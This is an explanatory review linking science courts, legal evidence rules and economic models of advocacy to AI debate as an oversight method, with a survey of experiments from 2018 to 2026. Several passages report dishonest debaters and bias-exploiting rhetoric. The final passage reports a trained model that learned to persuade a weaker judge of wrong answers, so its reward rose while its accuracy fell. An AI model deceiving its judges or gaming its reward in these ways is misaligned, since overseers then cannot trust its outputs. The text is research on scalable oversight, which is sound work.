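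Critics objected to nearly every part of this plan. They said that choosing which facts to examine is itself political, and that anyone who understands a dispute well enough to judge it has probably formed a view. They also said that adversarial contests reward winning rather than accuracy, and that an official verdict could silence scientists who disagreed, with some citing Galileo. The name "science court", which came from a journalist and which Kantrowitz never liked, also hurt the plan's reception.

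The proposal still gained support for a while. About 250 people attended a meeting on it in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, its most celebrated critic, came to the meeting and ended up endorsing a trial run. By January 1977 the leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed one too. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Ford, the new administration had other priorities, and the full-scale test never took place.

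Rudy Perpich, governor of Minnesota, tried to use a science court that same year in a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the utilities and the line's opponents never agreed to take part. Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, concluded from the attempt that the method could help with narrow regulatory questions on which scientists disagree, but not once a controversy has reached the public. Kantrowitz replied that Minnesota had never tried it. He also claimed that the mere threat of a science court had brought experts together to discuss routine breast x-rays for women under 50, and that professional societies had changed their advice as a result.

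A few small trials did go ahead at universities. In Syracuse, Mazur refereed a dispute over whether power lines harm health. Two scientists who believed that the lines were harmful sent him a list of factual claims, which their opponents criticized as vague and untestable. The two scientists rewrote the list, and their opponents generally thought the new version was much better. The two sides had argued in public for three years with almost no direct contact, and one side found that it had misunderstood the other's position.

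In this and other small trials, Mazur found that opponents disagreed about fewer facts than they had thought. Nobody could resolve the remaining disagreements without more data. He therefore came to think that a science court didn't need judges, only a referee to help each side state its claims clearly. He also noticed that the side losing the political argument always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be pushed.

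These trials suggest that opposed experts are good at locating their disagreement. A debate before a judge also requires that a judge from another field can tell who is right. The trials provide very little evidence about that, and the Syracuse trial stopped before there was anything to judge. Sevier later designed a new science court that combined adversarial and inquisitorial features. Participants in his experiments preferred it to other reforms and expected it to be more accurate, but their expectations don't show how often it would be right.

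### Rules of evidence for AI debate

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes borrowing from the law in a more limited way. It compares debate between AI systems to a trial, where the stakes are also high, rules restrict what advocates can do, and a human decides which account of the facts to believe. Courts have long experience with such contests, and many of their exclusion rules, such as Rule 403, keep out relevant evidence that is likely to lead people to the wrong conclusion. The post therefore treats these rules as a record of which arguments tend to mislead. Developers could train AI debaters not to use such arguments, or have a mediator remove them before the judge sees them.

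One commenter liked the comparison but asked why the rules would have developed towards truth. The rules might instead have come to serve the legal system's other purposes, and the people who changed them could have been mistaken about which kinds of evidence cause wrong decisions.

The post's author replied that finding the truth is the stated goal of the rules of evidence and explains most of their content. The relevance test is easy to pass and closely resembles how Bayesian reasoning treats evidence, and most exceptions make sense as corrections for people's failures to reason that way. The legal system pursues its other aims mostly outside these rules, for instance through time limits and the standard of proof. Privileges, such as the one for lawyers and their clients, are rules of evidence that do serve other aims, and courts interpret them narrowly for that reason.

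This is a good answer to the suggestion that the rules have some other purpose, but it does not refute the commenter's second point. Judges and legislators may sincerely want to protect jurors from misleading evidence and still be wrong about which evidence misleads them. Because courts rarely discover that a verdict was mistaken, a rule that keeps out useful evidence could last a very long time.

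Rule 403 would also be hard for a mediator to apply. To decide that an argument is more misleading than informative, the mediator has to know roughly how strong it is, and debate is needed because the AI systems understand the subject better than the people supervising them. A more specific rule, like the one against hearsay, is easier to apply but will exclude some good evidence. Researchers could test whether a given rule helps by running debates on questions with known answers and having the mediator enforce the rule in half of them.

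## Economic models of competing advocates

In the laboratory trials, the better procedure depended on what each party knew. Economists can specify such details exactly in a model and work out what follows. In the models discussed here, a principal must make a decision that depends on facts known to people with a stake in the result. The principal acts as the judge and might be a court, a buyer or a town council.

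The results of these models depend heavily on whether the interested parties can lie. In some models they hold verifiable evidence, which they can withhold but not forge. In others they can lie without direct penalty, and economists call their claims cheap talk.

### The sceptical judge

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) introduced games of persuasion, in which an interested party chooses which verifiable facts to show. Suppose the firm that built the collapsed bridge has an inspection report grading its steel from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with all five grades equally likely. The better the judge thinks the steel was, the lower the damages the court will order. The firm can show the report or withhold it, but it can't alter the grade.

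If the judge treats silence as a sign of average steel, grade 3, a firm with a 4 or a 5 will show its report. Realising this, the judge will conclude that a silent firm has a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2. A firm with a 3 then does better to show its report. That leaves only grades 1 and 2 behind the silence, with an average of 1.5, so a firm with a 2 shows its report as well. Only a firm with the worst steel stays silent, and the judge can infer its grade. Economists call this unravelling. A judge who assumes the worst about silence from the start forces the same disclosures at once.

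Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, tested the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the judge is strategically sophisticated and knows which facts matter and what the parties want. No opponent was needed in the bridge case, but the judge had to know that the report existed and that the firm wanted to show a high grade.

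The argument weakens if the firm may have nothing to show. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody inspected the steel, and a firm without a report can't prove that it has none. Firms with a 1 or a 2 can now hide among the firms that have no report. A judge who reasons correctly will rate a silent firm's steel at about 2.6, so a firm with a 2 still gains by staying silent. Assuming the worst would no longer be accurate, because it would treat every uninspected firm as if it had used the worst steel. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, studied an arbitrator in this position, who must set compensation but can't verify how much the parties know. He concluded that the unravelling argument then "has no force", although the arbitrator can still follow a fairly simple rule.

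### When an opponent can replace scepticism

A naive judge who always takes silence to mean grade 3 will be too generous to a firm with a 1 or a 2. If the driver's family has also obtained the report through discovery, the family will show a 1 or a 2, and the firm will show a 4 or a 5. Neither side gains by showing a 3, but the judge already assumes that grade, and so gets every case right without having to understand anyone's motives.

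Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can reduce the need for a sophisticated judge in this way if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, but competition alone is not generally enough. If the second party were the firm's steel supplier, for example, both would want the judge to believe the steel was good, and neither would reveal a 2. The opponent also needs the evidence, or at least a clue to it, as in Block and colleagues' experiment.

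The two sides could also collude to hide the report. If only damages are at stake, they have little reason to, because every dollar the firm saves is a dollar the family loses. But if the judge's finding also determines whether the firm can build more bridges, the firm might pay the family more than it would win in court and still profit, leaving the people who later drive over those bridges at risk.

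### Claims that can be false

If the inspectors report only by word of mouth, the firm and the family can each claim any grade they like. The firm will always claim a 5 and the family a 1, so the judge learns nothing from either of them, however sceptical the judge is. Cheap talk is not always this uninformative. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) notes that a second expert can improve matters in some models, depending on what the experts want, how many dimensions the question has and the order in which the experts speak.

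Sanesi and Vaccari's own model falls between cheap talk and verifiable evidence. The parties can lie, but larger lies cost them more, for instance because they carry greater legal or reputational risks. In a simplified example with one such party, the sceptical judge is a town that has to approve or reject a builder's bridge design. The design's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10, and the town should approve it only if its quality is above zero. Approval is worth $4 million to the builder, and each point of exaggeration costs the builder $1 million.

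If the town approves any design that the builder rates at 2 or more, builders with designs as poor as −2 will find it worthwhile to claim a 2. If the town requires a 4 instead, a builder whose design is below zero would have to spend more than $4 million on the lie. Only good designs then win approval, although builders with designs between 0 and 4 still exaggerate. To get this result, the town has to reject a builder who reports a 3, even if the report is honest.

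A sceptical judge can therefore do better with one biased source than with two. Whether a judge would be this sceptical depends on how they interpret unexpected reports. Sanesi and Vaccari apply the same standard for reasonable interpretations to both cases, and find that an opposed second source helps the judge if lying costs that source enough. The second source also tells some lies, but these disappear as lying becomes more costly, while its presence continues to restrain the first. When both sources speak, they are truthful about clear cases and sometimes exaggerate about close ones. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) points out that a judge who hears such conflicting advice might be expected to make wrong choices.

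The parties may also decide that testifying isn't worthwhile. Emons and Fluet, in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, let each side slant the evidence at a cost and found that the two never both testify. A party testifies when the evidence strongly favours it, and neither does when the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expected.

Evidence that people can fake may still help a court deter bad conduct. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* studies fines based on evidence whose cost depends on how the person behaved. A builder who maintained a bridge can produce convincing maintenance records cheaply, while a negligent one has to pay for a good forgery. That difference in cost rewards maintenance even if the court never finds out which records are real. Sanchirico argues that unforgeable evidence is unlikely to be the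 best choice for such a system. His argument is of little use to a judge who needs to know what happened.

### The burden of proof

Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998) models disputes in which the parties can hide evidence but not forge it. It compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who listens to two opposing parties. The adversarial procedure is strictly better, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator can draw inferences from a party's failure to prove its case.

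A simplified version has 100 disputes between builders and families, and each side is right in 50 of them. Builders have an 80 per cent chance of finding proof of who is right, and families have a 40 per cent chance. An arbitrator investigating alone has a 60 per cent chance, the average of the two. Each party shows proof only if it helps that party's case.

The lone investigator finds the truth in 60 disputes and guesses in the other 40, so about 20 decisions are wrong. Under the adversarial procedure, builders prove 40 of their 50 good cases and families prove 20 of theirs. That also leaves 40 disputes without proof, but the family is right in 30 of them and the builder in 10. An arbitrator who finds for the family whenever neither side proves its case will make only 10 mistakes.

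The adversarial procedure does better only because the burden of proof is on the builder. If the arbitrator tossed a coin in the unproved cases, the procedure would produce 20 mistakes, the same number as the lone investigator. If the burden were on the family, as it is in an ordinary civil case, it would produce 30. So the arbitrator has to know which side would be more likely to have proof if it were right.

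In a draft of *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin attributed the result to increasing returns from a party's information. In the example, the arbitrator makes 20 mistakes if both parties have a 60 per cent chance of finding proof. If the builder's chance rises to 100 per cent and the family's falls to 20, the average is unchanged but the arbitrator makes no mistakes, because a builder without proof must be in the wrong. The lone investigator's returns are constant, since each extra percentage point in the chance of finding proof removes half a mistake.

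Two parties can outperform an investigator who knows more than they do on average. If families never found any proof, the arbitrator would still make only 10 mistakes, because the rule favours families when the builder is silent. In the simplified version, the builder's opponent therefore contributes nothing, and the arbitrator is again a sceptical judge who draws conclusions from one well-informed party's silence. If builders could forge proof, they would win all 100 disputes.

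Shin took the parties' information as given. Kim (2014), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition*, let advocates and judges decide how hard to look for it, and found that which system is more accurate depends on the circumstances. Kobayashi and Froeb's model suggests why there might be no general winner. Their adversarial court relies on the most favourable piece of evidence that each party produces, while their inquisitor takes the average of a sample. Suppose five engineers put the builder's share of the blame at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90 per cent. The adversarial court takes the midpoint of the two extremes, 50 per cent, while the inquisitor's average is 38, because the single estimate of 90 raises the midpoint more than the average. But when opinions are spread evenly between fixed limits, the midpoint of the extremes is a very good estimate of the centre.

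The parties may also agree on the evidence and disagree about what it means. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) treats a trial as a choice between two interpretations that the parties construct for a court that can't judge perfectly which fits better. An interpretation further from the most likely one wins less often, but the party gains more when it does win. Each side therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and a court that is worse at judging fit lets them exaggerate more.

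Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* found that using cross-examination to expose withheld evidence makes decisions worse unless the court adds safeguards. In their model, a party cross-examines to persuade the court that the opponent is hiding something, and has an interest in doing so whether or not this is true.

### Paying two people to argue opposite causes

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked in *Advocates* how to pay people to find evidence. They assumed that pay can depend only on the final decision, because the principal can't observe effort or write a contract that rewards particular pieces of information.

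Suppose a town may raise a speed limit, lower it or leave it alone. Studying the case for each change takes $1,000 worth of effort and has a 40 per cent chance of producing solid evidence. The town will change the limit if solid evidence turns up on only one side. If it finds evidence on both sides or neither, it will leave the limit alone.

The town could hire one investigator to study both cases. A bonus for leaving the limit alone would reward an investigator who did no work, so the town must pay the bonus only if the limit changes. An investigator who studies one case has a 40 per cent chance of causing a change. Studying both raises this only to 48 per cent, because the second study sometimes cancels out the first. The second study costs the investigator $1,000, so the bonus must be at least $1,000/0.08, or $12,500, to make it worth doing. The town then expects to pay 0.48 × $12,500,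 or $6,000, for work that costs the investigator $2,000. If each study had a 50 per cent chance of success, the second would not make a change any more likely, and no bonus would persuade the investigator to do both.

Now suppose the town hires two advocates and pays each a bonus only if that advocate's side wins. An advocate wins by finding evidence when the opponent finds none, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 per cent. A bonus of about $4,167 is enough to make the work worthwhile and gives each advocate an expected pay of $1,000, so the town gets both studies for $2,000 instead of $6,000. Advocates cost less because neither has to be paid to look for evidence that might lose them their bonus.

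A single investigator who finds evidence on both sides also has a reason to hide the evidence for one side, since there is no reward for presenting a balanced case. Advocates will hide evidence too, but each has an opponent looking for the evidence they would leave out.

The savings disappear if the advocates collude. They can agree that only one will investigate and that they will share any bonus. That advocate then wins 40 per cent of the time, for an expected bonus of about $1,667 and a joint profit of $667 after the cost of the study. If both investigate honestly, they only break even. When they collude, they act as the single investigator the town was trying to avoid, and the town hears only one side.

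Advocates have an even stronger incentive to forge evidence. An advocate with fake evidence wins whenever the opponent finds nothing, which happens 60 per cent of the time, so forgery is profitable if it costs less than $2,500. The town also has to recognise solid evidence and have some idea of how hard it is to find. If a polished presentation could easily sway the town, advocates could earn the same bonus by polishing their presentations.

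The later paper *Partisan Advocates* relaxes the assumption about pay. It allows contracts to reward the information that experts provide as well as the decision, and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial experts. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) considers partisanship that comes from beliefs rather than bonuses. Its advisers want the same thing as the decision maker but start with different beliefs about the facts. An adviser who disagrees more has a stronger incentive to investigate, but reveals less of what the investigation finds. Even with only one adviser, the decision maker does best to choose someone who disagrees at least somewhat.

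### Which counterargument answers which argument

A judge who doesn't have time to hear everything the advocates know can decide wrongly, even if the advocates are honest and well informed. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) asked which rules of debate would lead to the fewest such mistakes.

In one of their examples, an expert has written five reports, one for each weekday, on which of two television channels had the better programmes. A judge wants to choose the channel that won on at least three days. The two debaters have read all the reports, and each wants a particular channel to win whatever the results. They can't lie, and they can cite only reports that favour their own side. The judge has time to hear just two reports. There are 32 possible combinations of results, all counted equally.

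A judge who heard one report from each side and counted them would nearly always have a tie, and breaking ties with a coin toss would give an average of 15 mistakes across the 32 combinations. Letting one debater cite two reports works better, though accepting any two still leads to 10 mistakes. The judge can cut these to four by requiring that the two reports both come from Monday to Wednesday or both from Thursday and Friday. A debater whose channel won on three days can always meet this requirement, while many whose channel won on only two days can't.

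If both debaters speak at once, the best rule leads to five mistakes. But if Channel A's debater speaks first and Channel B's replies, the judge can reduce the number to three. Here is Glazer and Rubinstein's rule, with weekdays replacing their five numbered aspects.

| Channel A's debater cites | Channel B's debater wins only by citing |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
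| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

If A's debater cites Monday, B's debater has to reply with Tuesday. Wednesday's report contains just as much information, but if B's debater cites it, he in effect admits that Tuesday also favours A. The judge then knows that A won on Monday and Tuesday and lost on Wednesday, so A has a 75 per cent chance of having the majority. Like the firm's silence, the reply is informative because of what the debater could have said instead.

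The three remaining mistakes occur when A won only on Monday and Tuesday, only on Wednesday and Thursday, or only on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule of this length does better. They also prove that, oddly, every optimal rule has some pairs of arguments in which neither is a good answer to the other. In the table, Monday and Wednesday don't answer each other, so whichever a debater cites first prevails.

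People seem to have some intuition for such rules. When Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students how to answer Tuesday's report, about 69 per cent chose Wednesday over Thursday. Another 38 students had to counter evidence that education had declined in Bangkok with evidence that it had improved in another capital. Half chose Manila, the nearest option, over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, although distance has nothing to do with the question. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that this preference, which many people would call a fallacy, may be a sensible response to limited time. The surveys were small, and the students may simply have found nearby cities and days more relevant.

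People don't debate by tables like the one above, and Glazer and Rubinstein think real rules have to be easy to state in ordinary language. For example, a judge could require debaters to answer a city in the Far East with another in the Far East, and any other city with one outside it. This rule leads to seven mistakes, while letting a single debater win by citing two cities from the same group leads to only four. So a single speaker may be better than two when the rules must be simple.

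The judge must also know that the debaters have read every report. Otherwise B's debater might fail to cite Tuesday out of ignorance, and the judge would be wrong to treat this as an admission. Announcing the rule in advance also helps. If the judge decides only after hearing the arguments, the judge and debaters may settle on the best rule or on a natural-looking pattern of argument that leads to seven mistakes. A judge who takes each argument at face value must again decide by tossing a coin.

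Other models treat arguments unequally for different reasons. In *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias*, Spiegler found that arguments against an option do more to settle a debate about several issues than arguments for it. In later work, Glazer and Rubinstein considered a judge who can check only part of what a speaker claims. In one of their examples, a lawyer says two witnesses contradict each other, but the judge has time to question only one of them.

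*Debates and Decisions* also mentions a debate design that always produces the correct outcome. A's debater names three days on which Channel A supposedly won, without proving any of the claims, and B's debater wins by showing that Channel B won on one of those days. If A has a majority, its debater can name three days on which A won, and B's debater cannot refute any of them. If A does not have a majority, at least one of the three claims must be false, and B's debater can refute it with a single report. Glazer and Rubinstein set this design aside because they wanted to study arguments and counterarguments. The design works even if A's debater lies, as long as B's debater knows which claim is false and is able and willing to prove it.

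## AI debate compared with courts and models of advocacy

In the design that Glazer and Rubinstein set aside, one debater makes sweeping claims and the other wins by refuting any one of them. AI debate works on the same principle, but its claims can be far too large for the judge to check. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, so training pushes each to win as often as it can. After training, developers can ask for an answer without running a debate.

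Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither lists everything relevant, such as the beaches or the weather in Hawaii. If Alice switched to Hawaii now, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The debate follows one path through a large tree of possible arguments. If both debaters argue well, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as a novice can guess which of two Go professionals is stronger from the final score of one game.

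AI debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and that training can find this strategy.

### Narrowing a huge claim to one step

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a fast algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If a more powerful system proposes solutions, the judge can also deal with questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Letting a second system attack the proposal extends the judge's reach again, as does each further turn. If *q*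 is the question and *H* is the judge, Alice can win when

∃*x*<sub>0</sub> ∀*x*<sub>1</sub> ∃*x*<sub>2</sub> … *H*(*q*, *x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …) = 1.

This means she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts her answer. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though it may need an astronomical amount of time.

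Counting prime numbers is an example. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must also say how many are below 8, and she truthfully says four. That commits her to three between 8 and 15, where there are only two, so Bob points to that half. Alice truthfully says that one of them is between 8 and 11. That commits her to two between 12 and 15, where there is only one, so Bob points to that range. She correctly says that one of these is 12 or 13, so the other must be 14 or 15. If she chooses 15, the judge finds that it is divisible by three, and Bob wins.

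Each exchange halves the range, so 100 exchanges are enough to narrow all the numbers up to 2<sup>100</sup> down to one. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number. The best direct method that Irving and colleagues knew of would take roughly 2<sup>50</sup> steps, or about a million billion.

Bob can play like this only if he knows the right count for every range. Irving and colleagues assume that debaters have unlimited computing power, and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The analogy shows that a debate can settle questions a weak judge couldn't settle alone, if the players are strong enough and the judge makes no mistakes.

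### A test with six pixels

"AI Safety via Debate" reports one formal experiment, which used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. Without a debate, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 per cent with four. In the debate, an honest player named the true digit and a liar named another. They took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not falsify, and the judge picked whichever of the two digits looked more likely. The honest player won on 88.9 per cent of images with six pixels and 85.2 per cent with four, even though the liar could use whichever of the nine possible lies worked best.

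The honest player's success depended heavily on the liar having to commit to one lie. Without this requirement, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest player's success rate fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four.

The result is weak evidence about human judges. This judge had no opinions for a debater to flatter, and it evaluated pixels rather than arguments. The players chose their moves by testing thousands of continuations on the judge, which nobody can do with a human judge. Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. If Alice said that a small rectangle contained the cat's green eye and Bob called it a blade of grass, Alice could ask why there was no green above or below it. Irving and colleagues found it extremely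 difficult to lie in this game, but they played it only informally.

### What debate changes about a trial

Irving and colleagues consider legal argument a useful analogy for AI debate because experts in court explain technical details to untrained judges and juries. They suggest that knowing when such arguments reach the truth would help people design AI debates. But they note that the two debating systems, Alice and Bob, can choose what to argue for, unlike lawyers. For example, a lawyer for a firm that built a collapsed bridge has to defend the firm, whereas Alice and Bob could both blame the cheap steel. Irving and colleagues find this reassuring because neither system starts out assigned to fool the judge.

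In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, advocates are cheap to hire because each argues for a fixed cause. The zero-sum reward in debate is supposed to motivate research in a similar way, since Bob gains by finding a mistake in whatever answer Alice gives.

AI debate also punishes mistakes more severely than competitive debate or a court does. Competitive debaters lose marks if they leave any of their opponent's arguments unanswered, but Bob can win by exposing a flaw in just one of Alice's. A jury that caught the firm's engineer in an error could still find for the firm on the rest of the evidence. AI debate needs the harsher rule because the judge has to rely on one line of argument to assess all the others. If Alice could still win after Bob exposed a false statement, the judge would have less reason to trust the statements he didn't challenge.

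Irving and colleagues worry that judges will find this rule unnatural. If Bob makes a moving point and a dull one, and Alice shows that the dull one was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one. The rule also works poorly when a case rests on many pieces of weak evidence. For such cases, they suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it.

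Experiments have largely dropped the freedom to choose sides. The digit test assigned one player to lie, on the reasoning that if honesty beats every lie, a system trained to win will become honest. This reasoning is fair when the honest player nearly always wins. The leading experiments of 2023 and 2024 also assigned answers, both in debates and in consultancy, a comparison condition where a single adviser argues for one answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges did worse under consultancy than under debate when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that this can make consultancy look artificially weak, because a real adviser might never have endorsed the wrong answer. One of the 2024 experiments included a version where one debater chose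 its answer, though the other still had to oppose it.

Debaters that can choose a side may not choose the one that matches their own views. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, first recorded four language models' answers to 145 moral and other subjective questions. They then described to each model a judge who would probably disagree with it, such as a vindictive person for a model that put duty before retribution, and asked it to choose a side to defend. The models tended to choose the side that the judge seemed to favour, but they were more persuasive when they argued for their original views. The real judge was another model instructed to be objective, so siding with the described judge was unlikely to help them win. The questions also had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether letting debaters choose leads to more accurate verdicts.

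### Judges who forget that debaters select their evidence

Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey studied a simplified game called feature debate in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. The world consists of a list of features, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Both debaters know every feature, and each reveals one per round. After the last round, the judge estimates the answer, and the debater whose answer is closer to the estimate scores higher.

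If there are at least as many rounds as relevant features, the debate reaches the truth because either debater can reveal them all alone, but with one round fewer, the result can be as wrong as possible. Suppose the judge must decide whether a lottery ticket has won. A win requires four matching digits, each with a one in ten chance of matching, and this ticket has all four. With four rounds, the honest debater can show every digit. With three, it can show only three matches, while the opponent reveals irrelevant features such as the ticket's colour, so the judge puts the chance of a win at only 10 per cent. If matches were even rarer, the judge would be almost certain that the ticket had lost.

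A judge who was sceptical in the way economists describe would get this right. The opponent could have won by showing one digit that didn't match, so its failure to show one implies that all the digits matched. Kovařík and Carey's judge misses this clue because they assume the judge treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them. A judge in an AI debate would often have better grounds for scepticism than a court. The firm in the bridge case might have had no inspection report to disclose, but in feature debate both debaters know everything and the judge knows what each of them wants.

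A judge's scepticism doesn't help when both debaters have more to say than time allows. Suppose there are 20 independent reasons to believe a claim and five equally strong reasons to doubt it. After five rounds the judge has heard five reasons on each side, and neither debater has been silent. The law students in Lind and colleagues' experiment also made lopsided evidence look more balanced than it was. Kovařík and Carey suggest that if changing the order of the speakers greatly changes their rewards, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. Carro and colleagues found an order effect in the models they tested in 2025, with a significant advantage for whoever spoke second.

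*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models a judge facing any number of AI systems, all of which know which of two answers is right. The systems commit to answers in turn and then present evidence. The judge adds up the evidence without considering how the systems selected it, and rewards a randomly chosen system from those that backed the winning answer. In one version, evidence for the right answer is very slightly stronger, but the systems very slightly prefer the judge to be wrong.

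With two AI systems, both tell the truth, because a liar would lose to a truthful opponent on the evidence. With three, the answer with two supporters wins, even if it is false. If the first two disagree, the third can win with either answer, and it prefers the false one. The others foresee this, so all three lie. Sornwanee proves that every larger even number of systems produces the truth and every larger odd number produces a lie. The pattern reverses if the truth is slightly harder to support and the systems slightly prefer the judge to be right.

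This is a concern only if the judge mistakes the number of advocates for the weight of the evidence. A judge who knew that such systems can always find something to say for either answer would have no reason to count the advocates.

### Debates before human judges

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes OpenAI's 2019 tests of debate with people. The debates were about tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes. They had planned to use Mechanical Turk workers as judges, but the workers rushed. Debate was unreliable even when able, motivated judges spent about an hour on it.

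Dishonest debaters could ignore questions, pretend not to understand them, or frame the problem misleadingly and then say only true things about it. Barnes and colleagues responded by making debaters narrow the dispute to one claim at a time. Dishonest debaters then used vague wording and claimed to have meant whatever suited them at that point in the argument.

The team's remedy was a form of cross-examination in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which doesn't know where the argument went next. If the copy's answer contradicts the opponent's present position, the debater can show both to the judge. A court can question two witnesses separately, but it can't make a witness forget what has happened since they last spoke. With human debaters, Barnes and colleagues could only approximate this method, for instance by using teams of two, but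 they thought it helped.

From 2022 to 2024, experiments moved to questions about long texts, and later to other subjects. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. In 2022, short debates did not improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges under these conditions, but debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

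The legal experiments support the same conclusion. Both debaters had the whole text, as they would after perfect discovery, so each could see what the other left out. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the text. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from finding the right passage for the judge rather than from helping the judge reason.

The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues is a harder test, because the debaters had no secret text and differed from the judges only in ability. Across five experiments, 507 people judged arguments about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each arguing for an assigned answer. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

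After reading a debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single consultant it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. Debate clearly corrected some mistaken beliefs, but there were only two possible answers, so 57.6 per cent is not far above guessing and is far below the 90 per cent that OpenAI wanted. Combining several people's verdicts by a weighted vote did better, at 65.3 per cent. Deliberation was riskier because, in panels of similar judges, outnumbered members gave up a correct initial answer more often than a wrong one, though the pattern reversed in more diverse panels. This would matter to courts that rely on juries if it holds for human jurors in general.

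Rhetoric can also sway these judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most versions, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, using jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated appeals to an early impression. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. None of the four tricks had a statistically significant effect by itself.

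Liu and colleagues' figure may be higher than a real debate would produce. They kept a rewritten speech only if it had already swayed at least one of six model judges. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so nobody pointed out the fallacies or asked what the jargon meant. An opponent who did so might have reduced the effect.

### Critics before model judges

Developers want language models to do much of the judging because people are slow and expensive. Results with model judges have been mixed. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 per cent. The fall was not quite statistically significant.

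In Elasky and colleagues' version of debate, one model solves a programming or logic problem, and a second model, the critic, decides whether to agree with the solution. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. They compared this with consultancy, which has no critic, in five combinations of models, using a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three combinations and made no difference in the other two.

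The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. Where it failed, judges tended to treat the critic's disagreement as testimony and stop checking for themselves. Jurors have the same difficulty with expert witnesses. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because an objection is of little use to a judge who can't or won't test it. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect. This critic was free to agree, so it was closer to a court-appointed expert than to opposing counsel.

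Debate is meant to train models, and training gives them far more opportunity to learn a judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. They withheld the correct answers during training and used them only to measure accuracy. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to persuade it of wrong ones, and the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

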